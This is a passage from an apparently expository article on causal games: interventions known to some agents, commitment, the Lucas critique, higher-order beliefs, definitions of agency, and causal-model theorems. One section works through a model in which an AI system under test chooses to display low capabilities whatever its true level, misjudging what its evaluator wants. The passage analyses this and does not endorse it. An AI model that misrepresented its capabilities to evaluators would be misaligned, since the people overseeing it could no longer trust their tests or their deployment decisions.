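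Merely learning that she went to university gives a different answer, 4 or 3.5. Her attendance rules out the first equilibrium, and under the second it shows that she is hard-working, so only 1 is subtracted from her payoff for attending.

They then consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, but this time the firm knows about it. The firm can therefore no longer infer a worker's temperament from a degree. It expects 0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting, so it hires everyone, and the worker gets 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

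These two queries differ both in the change and in who knows about it. One can separate the two by working out the missing cases:

| Worker's expected utility | Firm does not know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must go to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

For either change, the worker does at least as well when the firm knows about it as when it doesn't. A firm that knows a degree is uninformative has no reason to treat workers with and without one differently, while a firm that doesn't know still treats the degree as informative.

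### Changes that only some agents can see

Hammond and colleagues treat a change as known to everyone or to no one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* also allows changes that only some agents know about. For example, the worker might have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't told her about.

The article builds every such change out of four primitive interventions:

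- replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, as when someone sends the worker to university
- fixing a mechanism, such as the incumbent's rule
- adding an ordinary variable
- removing an ordinary variable

These are enough because one can always add all the variables of the new game, remove all those of the old one, and give the agents their new rationality relations. More usefully, one can always arrange the steps in stages so that each agent's view of the game matches the state of the game after some stage. A later stage may undo an earlier one, which is how the worker and the firm can each know of a change that the other has missed. To find the outcome, one solves the game at each stage and fixes the rules of the agents who will see no later changes before moving on.

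One use is in analysing commitment, where an agent binds itself to a rule in order to influence others. The article borrows an example in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Bottom | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from top than from bottom, so the leader plays top. The follower answers with left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to bottom and the follower knows this, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

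The leader does best by committing to play top with probability 2/3, which gives it a payoff of about 3.67. This assumes that the follower, which is indifferent between left and right at that probability, plays right. If the leader played top even slightly more often, the follower would switch to left and the leader's payoff would fall to about 1.67, so a cautious leader would stay a little below 2/3.

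As in the entry game, a commitment is useless if nobody hears of it. If the leader secretly binds itself to bottom, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1, which is less than it had to begin with. (*Characterising Interventions* puts this payoff at 2, but the payoffs it lists make it 1.)

The same tools apply to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs the rules of a game to lead self-interested agents to a desired result. ("Mechanism" has a different meaning here.) A designer might want the firm's hiring rule not to depend on how workers decide about university. Sending everyone to university achieves this, because the firm then has nothing to learn from the workers' rule. Hiding degrees from the firm also achieves it.

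Sometimes agents make the same choice whether or not they know about a change beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a designer raises the sentence for mutual defection from two years to three. Defecting is still best, so both prisoners defect whether or not they know about the change, and they serve six years in total instead of four.

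A regulator's position is usually harder. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. Their model has two insurers. For 72% of customers, switching insurer costs £38, and the other 28% never switch. Before the ban, each insurer charges new customers £206, which just covers its costs, and renewing customers £244. The regulator expected the ban to leave customers better off on average, but in the model the insurers know about the ban and set new prices of £288 and £250, which leaves the average customer about £29 worse off.

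Those prices are not a stable prediction, because one insurer or the other could earn more by charging £1 less. Which one depends on whether indifferent customers stay or switch. But the regulator can't use the old prices to predict what the insurers will charge after the ban either.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, long before mechanised graphs, the economist Robert Lucas objected to forecasts of this kind, which governments made with statistical models of the economy to compare policies. He argued that the relations in such a model largely reflect the decision rules of households and firms, and that the best decision rules depend on how the government behaves. A new policy will therefore change the relations that the forecaster estimated from data on the old one.

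The classic example is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

because firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed on wages. Under the old policy, inflation is 0% or 4% each year with equal probability, so people expect 2%. The records then show 6% unemployment in years without inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. A government that reads this as a fixed trade-off might choose 4% inflation every year in the hope of keeping unemployment at 4%. But if people understand the new policy, they expect 4%, and unemployment is 5%. The government gets the inflation without the jobs.

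Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, give three conditions for the argument to hold. First, people must be forward-looking, so that their decisions depend partly on what they expect policymakers to do. Second, the systematic part of policy must change, not just a single decision. Third, people must be able to observe the change, so that their forecasts change with it. These forecasts don't have to be perfect, and it is enough if, for example, people expect tax cuts in recessions and tax rises in booms.

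The premise that the public observes the policy is the easiest to doubt. Few households study how a central bank sets interest rates, and even an attentive one sees only individual decisions and has to infer the rule from them. If nobody notices the new policy, it is a post-policy change for the public, and the old relation still holds.

Suppose people in the Phillips curve example initially think there is a 10% chance that the government has switched to 4% inflation every year. Each further year of 4% inflation doubles the odds that it has, because 4% inflation is certain under the new policy but had a probability of one half under the old one. If b is the probability they assign to the new policy, they expect inflation of 2 + 2b, and unemployment is 4 + b. Unemployment starts at 4.1% and reaches about 4.5% after three years and 4.8% after five. Slow learning delays the effect that Lucas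 described but doesn't prevent it. But if only a quarter of the public ever noticed the switch, unemployment would settle at 4.25%, and the old relation would still be a fair guide.

Economists who accepted the critique pointed to the 1970s, when models built in the late 1960s failed to predict how output, employment and prices would respond to unusually large deficits and rapid money creation. Such a failure would be expected if people had changed their rules, but it is weak evidence that they did, because the models could have failed for other reasons, such as the jump in oil prices. A more direct test is to estimate a relation before and after a known change of policy and check whether it shifted by more than chance would explain and by enough to matter for policy. A shift of a quarter of a percentage point in unemployment could easily be hidden by the economy's other fluctuations. The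 logic of the critique is hard to fault, but how far it undermines a given forecast depends on how many people notice the change, how quickly they notice it, and how much they have at stake.

### When agents disagree about the game

An agent may also have false beliefs about what others know. *Characterising Interventions* returns to the prisoner's dilemma for an example. Someone tells one prisoner, Alice, that both will go free if both cooperate, but the offer lapses before the other prisoner, Bob, chooses. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria of the game as Alice sees it. If she cooperates or defects at random while Bob defects, they serve 4.5 years in total on average, compared with 4 before the offer.

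This depends on what Alice thinks Bob believes. If she had known that he hadn't heard about the offer, she would have expected him to defect and would have defected too. Similarly, an incumbent that is right about every payoff still ends up with 0 if it signs a contract to fight and wrongly expects the entrant to hear about it.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to cases like these. Each agent has its own diagram of the game, and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about their beliefs, and so on.

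In their example, a human is testing an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low ones otherwise, and it chooses which level to display. The human can see the true level and wants to know whether the system is honest. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. But the system wrongly thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, can see only the displayed level, and wants to deploy it only if its capabilities are low.

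The system therefore always displays low capabilities and expects the human to deploy it. The human deploys it only when the display is truthful, which is 90% of the time. The system's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If it had understood the test, it would have been honest, and the human would have deployed it every time. Both are worse off because the system is mistaken about the human's mechanism.

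The standard way to model uncertainty about a game, due to the economist John Harsanyi, assumes that all the agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Foxabbott and colleagues show that this model can't describe the test. Whichever game is being played, the system gives it a probability of zero, so the shared starting probability of that game would also have to be zero. The human could then never have become certain of it by learning.

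A Nash equilibrium still exists in these games, but it is little help in predicting what will happen. It only requires each agent's policy to be best according to that agent's own beliefs. The human is certain that the test the system imagines isn't taking place, so any rule the human has for that test counts as a best response, however foolish. The rule could be to deploy only systems that display high capabilities. The system's best response would then be to display high capabilities every time, and this too would be an equilibrium. Nash equilibrium doesn't require the system to expect the human to behave sensibly in the game it thinks they are both playing.

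Foxabbott and colleagues instead propose working upwards from the deepest level of belief, with each agent at each step responding as well as it can to what it expects of the other. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects it to be truthful. The system then expects the human to deploy it only if it displays low capabilities, so its best response is always to display low capabilities. The human, who knows how the system reasons, then deploys it only if the display is truthful.

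The method has to stop at some assumption, in this case that the human takes the system to be truthful by default. In some games the prediction depends heavily on where one stops. Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which. If the guesser expects the left hand, a hider who knows this uses the right, a guesser who knows that guesses right, and a hider who anticipates that uses the left. Each extra level of belief changes one player's choice, so an observer who knows the payoffs but not how far the players reason cannot tell which hand holds the coin.

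## What an agent's adaptation shows about its causal knowledge

Someone who knows an agent's aims and what it knows about the relevant mechanisms can often work out its policy. But observers more often start with what a system does and want to find out what it knows about the effects of its actions, or whether it is an agent at all.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will charge a different price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

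The rock is a problem for definitions based only on a system's behaviour. In 2018, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by stating an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock might pass this test by accident, while the mouse on the ice might fail it, because its whole policy is "right" and no description could be much shorter. Their own definition avoids both problems, but applying it requires changing something, or knowing what would happen if one did, as well as observing the system.

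A mechanised causal graph turns the definition into a procedure for finding agents. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. In the mouse example, the mouse's choice is the decision and the cheese is the utility. The procedure finds no agent in a row of falling dominoes because none of their mechanisms responds to any other.

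The procedure makes mistakes in some games. If two agents share a utility, it attributes all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits only because others know its rule. Suppose a town lights a footpath to attract walkers, who enjoy the walk more when the path is lit and spend money in the town. They set out before they can see whether the lights are on, so they come because they know the town's rule is to light the path. Switching the lights on tonight therefore brings in nobody tonight. The procedure assumes that each agent takes the others' rules as given. Under that assumption the town has no reason to adapt, so the procedure classes the lighting as a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not solve it.

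### Counting the process that made the system

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room falls below 20 °C. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

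They conclude the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Suppose a program learns to play the mouse while the cheese is usually on the right, and its engineers then switch off the learning. The program will keep heading right after the cheese moves to the left. Retraining it with the cheese on the left would make it head left, so the training process adapts to the change even though the finished policy doesn't.

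Whether to count training as part of the system depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict what the finished policy will do once the cheese has moved should leave training out, because no more training will happen before then. Someone who wants to know why the policy heads right should include it, because the policy learned to do so by finding cheese there in training. Similarly, if a plumber had picked the rock out of a heap to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would have adapted to a wider pipe.

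The distinction between a frozen policy and a learning one is also not entirely sharp. Suppose a frozen program repeats its last direction if that led to cheese and otherwise switches. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, it heads right 70% of the time in the long run. After q falls to 0.1, it heads left 70% of the time, although the program is unchanged. If the graph includes the result of the last trial as an observation available to the program, the decision rule is the same before and after the change in q. If the graph omits that result, the decision rule is just the probability of heading right, which falls from 70% to 30%.

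Kenton and colleagues accept that the classification depends in this way on which variables the modeller includes. For example, if the modeller leaves out the mouse's choice but keeps its position, the position will be classified as the decision.

### Mechanisms that nobody can change

The definition depends on what a system would do if a mechanism were different, but many mechanisms, such as how strongly the Earth pulls on a climber, are beyond anyone's control. One could object that a mechanism nobody can set is the modeller's invention. If so, two people might disagree about whether to draw an arrow from gravity to the climber's decision rule, and no observation would show who was right.

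Kenton and colleagues would concede part of this. They require a definite procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including mechanisms, and say that causal relations are otherwise ill-defined. In the mouse example, repeated trials provide such a procedure, so the parameter q is as real as the bias of a coin, which we also have to estimate from many tosses.

The best reply to the gravity example is that adaptation only requires the act to have different effects, which can usually be arranged in several ways. The climber's rule depends on how likely a slip is and how bad the landing would be. An experimenter can change the first with better shoes and the second with a thick mat. If no such change is possible, a modeller can still argue for the arrow from how the system is built, for example by reading a program's code. But the objection then has some force, because the arrow is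 a conjecture that no experiment on the system has tested.

Another difficulty is that people respond to what they believe about a mechanism. If someone tells a householder that the heater has been rewired to cool the house, the householder will leave it off on a cold morning, whether or not the claim is true. This choice shows how the householder acts on that belief, but not whether they would have discovered a rewiring themselves.

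### From low regret to a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines how much a system must know to adapt well. It measures how well a system adapts by its regret, the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best available policy. The person who always carries an umbrella has an expected utility of −1.00, while the best policy has −0.34, so their regret is 0.66.

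Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent's policy is optimal after every change in the set, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility, even those the agent can't observe. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine the graph and probabilities approximately. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct model is enough for an agent to keep its regret low.

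The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and does not influence anything else in the environment that its utility depends on.
- The best policy depends on what the environment is like, so that no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent has low regret after every "local" change to any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change alters a variable's value without consulting any other variable, for example by fixing the needle or reversing its reading.
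- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the agent's utility function and which variables there are, and these include all common causes.

The result also holds only for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are cases where the numbers happen to cancel, such as when a variable changes the spread of the agent's utility but not its average.

The umbrella problem shows how the proof works. It meets the first condition because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Suppose a person must decide whether to carry the umbrella without seeing the barometer, and an experimenter truthfully tells them that someone has pushed the needle down. Let s be the probability of a storm in that case. The loss from carrying the umbrella is 1, and the expected loss from leaving it at home is 4s, so the person leaves it at home if s is below 25%.

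That choice alone shows only on which side of 25% the value of s lies. To find s itself, the experimenter adds another change. With probability r, and again with the person's knowledge, they force a storm. (The theorem allows this, even if the weather doesn't.) The probability of a storm is now r + (1 − r)s, and the person starts to carry the umbrella when it reaches 25%. If this happens at r*, then

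s = (0.25 − r*) / (1 − r*)

For example, if the person switches at r* = 6.25%, s must be 20%. If s is above 25%, the person carries the umbrella from the start, so the experimenter instead forces calm weather until the person stops carrying it.

The switching points differ between the ordinary hypothesis about barometers and its rival:

| | Pressure causes both needle and storm | Needle causes storm |
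|---|---|---|
| Needle pushed down | Starts carrying when the chance of a forced storm reaches 6.25% | Carries until the chance of forced calm reaches 64% |
| Needle pushed up | Starts carrying when the chance of a forced storm reaches 6.25% | Starts carrying when the chance of a forced storm reaches 23% |

An experimenter who saw only the person's choices about an umbrella could therefore tell that the needle has no effect on storms. Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the graph by starting from the direct causes of the agent's utility and working backwards. At each step they fix all the variables except one, which then depends only on its direct causes. The chance of a storm is 80% when the pressure is fixed at low and 0% when it is fixed at normal, wherever the needle is, so the graph has an arrow to the storm from the pressure but not from the needle. The needle is useful to the person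 only when they can see it, so the experimenter lets them see it to learn its mechanism.

Regret makes the switching points less precise. If the person tolerates a shortfall of up to 0.05, they might switch anywhere between r = 4.7% and r = 7.8%, and the experimenter's estimate of s could fall anywhere between 18.6% and 21.3%. Doubling the tolerated regret roughly doubles the error. If pushing the needle changed the chance of a storm by one percentage point, the experimenter could easily miss the effect. Similarly, Richens and Everitt's reconstruction may leave out arrows that represent weak effects.

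They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, and measured how errors in the recovered model depend on regret. This is a useful check on the algorithm, but the policies came from simulated data for very small problems, so it is not evidence about what any large trained system has learned.

### What the theorem does and does not cover

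Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned a causal model" in the sense that the model can be recovered from its policy. They call knowing such a policy functionally equivalent to knowing the model. This doesn't imply that the agent contains a separate map of causes and consults it. They mention a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Such experiments provide evidence about how a system stores what it knows, which the theorem leaves open.

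The theorem does constrain how an agent could have acquired its policy. Because the barometer's record of a thousand days fits both hypotheses, an agent with only that record can't be sure of low regret after someone pushes the needle. If it succeeds reliably, it must have had other evidence, such as the results of earlier interventions, or assumptions that happened to be right. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the task of adapting to new conditions.

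Richens and Everitt's first assumption, that the agent's decision does not alter its environment, excludes many of the decisions that matter most in practice. The theorem does not apply to the mouse, whose choice influences its position and therefore whether it finds cheese, or to a farmer who irrigates or a doctor who treats a patient. It does apply to a doctor who only assesses how ill patients are, and who moves to a ward where they have all had a drug with known effects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that alter the environment, because the assumption serves mainly to simplify the proofs, but they do not prove this. As it stands, the theorem does not cover an agent's knowledge of how its own acts lead to outcomes. In the umbrella problem, the effect of the act is part of the utility function, and the theorem concerns the agent's knowledge of everything else.

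*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related result for environments that an agent's actions do change. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see the current state. If the agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, one can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each new state. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a model of these probabilities.

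### What past behaviour leaves open

Richens and Everitt's experimenter sees what the agent does after every possible change. Real observers have usually seen an agent under one set of conditions and want to know what it will do under another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much these observers can infer. They generously assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, that the model correctly predicts the effect of each decision under the familiar conditions, and that the observer knows those effects too.

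In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have pressure at a certain level:

| | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at that level (40% of all patients) | 50% | 100% |
| Other patients (60%) | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. B has the better record at that level, but nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would fare there, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect recovery. All of them might recover on a given treatment, or none. Across all patients, B could therefore cure anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the familiar data exactly. In one, B cures 80% and A cures 20%. In the other,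 A cures 80% and B cures 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The observer can rule out a treatment if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. With the same recovery rates at the level in question, this would happen if more than two thirds of patients were at that level to begin with. If 90% of patients were, for example, B would cure at least 90% of all patients and A at most 55%, so the system would choose B. Behaviour is a better guide when the new conditions resemble ones that were already common.

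Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. The ranges widen if the system's beliefs about the familiar conditions may be slightly wrong, or if it pursues something that is only correlated with recovery. If the system learns that some mechanism has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were. The observer faces the same limit in inferring what the system believes. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if they would have done equally well as a member of another group. The observer can never tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions meet this standard, because the data don't include how anyone would have done in another group.

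These are worst-case limits, and an observer who knows more can draw stronger conclusions. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, the 60% would respond like the rest, and the system would choose B. Observing the system under several conditions also narrows the ranges. The limits are therefore consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which the observer can infer the whole model from the agent's behaviour only because they have seen it adapt to so many changes.

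### Learning that misses a mechanism

A system can learn continually and respond well to most changes without taking account of one particular mechanism. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies learners whose executed actions can differ from the ones they chose. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The extended model, called a modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the learner's policy.

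Worn actuators, the motors that move a robot's limbs, are a case of this. Suppose a robot can reach its destination by road, for a reward of 5, or along a ledge. On the ledge it can stride, for a reward of 10, or shuffle, for 6. A stumble gives −10. Because of a worn motor, 30% of the strides it chooses come out as stumbles. Choosing to stride is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and the best policy is to take the ledge and shuffle. Four learning methods settle on different policies:

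| Method | Route | On the ledge, chooses to | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Ledge | Shuffle | 6 |
| Q-learning | Ledge | Stride | 4 |
| Sarsa, updated with the chosen next action | Ledge | Stride | 4 |
| Sarsa, updated with the executed next action | Road | Stride | 5 |

Reward maximisation here means trying out whole policies and keeping those that earn more. The worn motor makes policies that rely on striding earn less, so this process selects against them without representing the motor.

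Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the total reward that follows from each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt's version records each result under the action that the robot executed. Stumbles are recorded under "stumble", so the entry for "stride" stays at 10. The algorithm values reaching the ledge at the best entry there, also 10, so the robot prefers the ledge to the road. Langlois and Everitt prove that this version converges to the policy that would be best if the robot always executed what it chose, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. More experience doesn't help because the robot learns what strides and stumbles lead to, but not that choosing to stride sometimes results in a stumble.

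Sarsa is a similar method that values the next state by the next action instead of the best one. When the chosen and executed actions differ, "the next action" could mean either. If the update uses the action that the policy chose, Sarsa ends up ignoring the wear, as Q-learning does. If it uses the executed action, the estimate for reaching the ledge includes the stumbles and drops to 4, so the robot takes the road. But if this robot finds itself on the ledge anyway, it still compares 10 with 6 and tries to stride, because it allows for the wear only in its future steps. The executed-action version may also fail to settle on any policy, because the wear can depend on the policy, as when a motor fails only if the robot uses it every time.

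These results depend on which action the robot records. If it recorded each result under the action it had chosen, the entry for "stride" would fall to 4, and Q-learning would find the best policy. The worn motor would then be one more reason why actions have uncertain effects. The mouse's ice can be treated either way too. With p = 0.25 and q = 0.9, a Q-learning mouse that records a slip to the left as "went left" still heads right and finds the cheese 30% of the time, when heading left would give it 70%. An experimenter would find a causal arrow to the mouse's decision rule from the placement of the cheese, but none from the ice.

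Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small simulated grid where a program can pick up a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards each action has a high chance of being random. After 100 million steps, Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that uses the chosen action favoured taking the whisky, while the other version of Sarsa and a reward-maximising method favoured avoiding it. The results matched the theory over 15 training runs, though Langlois and Everitt had made the grid smaller and the random actions more harmful to make learning easier. The experiment suggests that a learner that ignores the difference between the actions it chooses and the actions it performs won't learn to avoid damage that increases that difference. It doesn't show how common this is in larger systems, whose learning methods often combine several of these ideas.

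Richens and Everitt's theorem does not conflict with any of this. It excludes changes to the agent's own decision. It also applies only to agents with low regret, and a robot that keeps choosing to stride on a worn motor has high regret.

### When one part knows and another part acts

Causal knowledge can also be divided between the parts of a system. In actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action. Kenton and colleagues model each as an agent. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action the actor chose, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the reward that follows.

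Suppose such a system plays the mouse's part. The critic scores heading right at 0.70 and heading left at 0.30, and the actor heads right. Then the cheese moves to the left:

| | Score for right | Score for left | Actor heads | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | 0.70 |
| After the move, critic not yet updated | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | 0.30 |
| After the critic has updated | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | 0.70 |

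If the engineers froze the critic, the actor would keep heading right however long they trained it, because the actor responds to the world only through the critic. The mechanised graph has an arrow from the cheese's placement to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the cheese's placement to the actor's rule.

Whether the system is trying to get cheese therefore depends on how one divides it up. Taken separately, the actor only seeks high scores and the critic only tries to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues warn that a diagram in which the critic is the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no interest in influencing its surroundings. A coarser diagram gives the right answer by treating the actor and the critic as one agent that chooses actions to get reward. That agent adapts when the cheese moves, as long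 as the critic is still learning.

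## False causal beliefs that an agent's own actions confirm

An agent that keeps learning can still stay wrong about a mechanism forever, because its choices help determine what it sees. For example, a householder might hear that the heater now cools the house and therefore leave it off. If the rumour is false, the householder won't discover the mistake, because the house is cold every morning, as they expected.

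An agent can act on any belief about a mechanism, but it knows the mechanism only if the belief is true and based on evidence that would have been different if the mechanism had been different. For example, someone who believes their heater is broken may never turn it on. The cold mornings that follow are not evidence of this kind, because the house would be just as cold if the heater worked but was off.

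### Beliefs about whole causal models

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes the world with structural equations, each giving one variable's value as a function of others. Some variables, called background variables, have no equation and take new random values in each period. The agent knows the probabilities of those values but not which equations are true, so it assigns probabilities to several causal models, each of which is a set of equations.

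In each period the agent chooses an action, which consists of an intervention and a list of variables to observe afterwards. It values the action by the utility it expects in that period plus the discounted utility it expects in later periods, when it can use what it has learned.

After each observation, the agent discards every model that made the observation impossible and reweights the others by Bayes' rule. If this eliminates every model the agent believed in, Bayes' rule can't assign new probabilities. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a conditional probability system, which supplies fallback beliefs for any set of models that might remain. The agent ignores these fallback beliefs when it plans, because it is certain that it won't need them.

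A steady state is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is the best one according to the beliefs, and what the agent observes after taking it leaves those beliefs unchanged. The agent therefore repeats the action.

### The ritual and the bounty

In one of their two main examples, the members of an imaginary tribe get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual, because they believe that the sun would not rise without it. Suppose that a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual costs 1:

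| | What the tribe expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the ritual | Sunrise: 9 | Sunrise: 9 |
| Skip it | No sunrise: 0 | Sunrise: 10 |

The tribe performs the ritual, expects 9 and gets 9. Its belief is wrong only about the second row, which it never sees, so this is a steady state. The tribe gets 1 less than it could every day, forever.

The other example is a story about colonial India, in which a British governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start to breed cobras for the money, and many of the snakes escape. Halpern and colleagues give the snake population a level of 0, 1 or 2. Each level costs the Governor 2, and the bounty costs him 1:

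| | What the Governor expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the bounty | Level 0: −1 | Level 2: −5 |
| Pay nothing | Level 1: −2 | Level 1: −2 |

The Governor pays the bounty because he expects −1 with it and −2 without it, but he gets −5. That result was impossible under his model, so he falls back on one that includes breeding, withdraws the bounty and gets −2 from then on.

The tribe and the Governor both start out certain of a false model. The Governor discovers his mistake because it makes the bounty look attractive, so he tries it, whereas nobody in the tribe tries skipping the ritual because their mistake makes that look terrible. Errors that make an act look worse than it is therefore tend to last longer. They can also be harmless. If the bounty had cost 3, the Governor would have expected −3 from paying it. He would have been right not to pay it, but he would have gone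 on believing that nobody would breed snakes.

The Governor's recovery also depends on his fallback belief, which Halpern and colleagues assume to be the true model. He might instead have concluded that the snakes were multiplying for some other reason and would have been even more numerous without the bounty. He would then have kept paying it and seen no evidence against his new belief.

### Whether beliefs settle

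Halpern and colleagues prove that behaviour always reaches a steady state if nothing in the world is random and the agent's initial or fallback beliefs cover the true model. There are finitely many models, and each change of belief permanently eliminates at least one, so the changes must end. They may end at a false belief, as the tribe's case shows. In such a steady state, the agent's action also has the highest immediate utility according to its beliefs. The agent no longer gives up immediate utility for information, because it doesn't expect to gain any information.

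Neither result holds if the background variables are random. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. It is sure that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but it doesn't know which is which. Both actually pay out 50% of the time. While the agent pulls the right-hand lever, it wins half the time, as it would expect if the left-hand lever were the better one. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the left-hand lever by 2/3 and each loss multiplies them by 2, so a win and a loss together raise them by a third. Eventually the agent switches to the left-hand lever, and the evidence starts to favour the right-hand one. The agent keeps switching forever, because every result is possible under both of its models.

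Randomness can also make an agent keep paying for information it never gets. For example, a gardener wants to know which of two minerals her soil lacks. She buys a test that she believes gives an answer half the time. In fact the test is faulty and always inconclusive. An inconclusive result is equally likely whichever mineral is missing, so her beliefs stay the same and she buys another test. She never suspects the test, as a real gardener soon would, because she considers only models in which it works.

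### Fitting the wrong graph to one's own data

The tribe has no data on mornings without the ritual. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), the economist Ran Spiegler studies agents that can go wrong even with data on every act. Such an agent has a fixed causal graph, fills in the probabilities from long-run frequencies, and chooses the act that looks best given those probabilities. The frequencies depend partly on the agent's own behavior.

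His best-known example is the "dieter's dilemma". Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives it the following numbers. A dieter decides each day whether to take a supplement. She is healthy on half of all days, whatever she does. A chemical in her blood is at an abnormal level only on days when she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. Being healthy is worth 1, and the supplement costs k. The true graph is

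supplement → chemical ← health

but the dieter mistakes the symptom for a cause and believes

supplement → chemical → health

To estimate what the supplement does, she combines its effect on the chemical with the relation between the chemical and health. She is never healthy when the level is abnormal. How often she is healthy when it is normal depends on q, the share of days on which she takes the supplement. The level is normal on all healthy days, which are 0.5 of the total, and on the unhealthy days when she took the supplement, which are 0.5q. Hence

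P(healthy | normal level) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

The level is always normal if she takes the supplement and normal half the time if she doesn't. According to her graph, the supplement therefore raises her chance of being healthy by half of 1/(1 + q):

| Share of days with supplement | Believed chance of health with it | Believed chance without it | Believed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
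| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true benefit is zero in every row.

Suppose the supplement costs 0.4. If the dieter never takes it, she thinks it is worth 0.50 and starts. If she takes it every day, she thinks it is worth 0.25 and stops. Only when she takes it on a quarter of days does the believed benefit equal the cost, so that she is content to go on as she is. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium. Every act that the agent performs with positive probability must maximise its expected utility, according to its own graph fitted to the data that its behaviour generates. For costs between 0.25 and 0.5, the equilibrium share is

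q = (1 − 2k) / 2k

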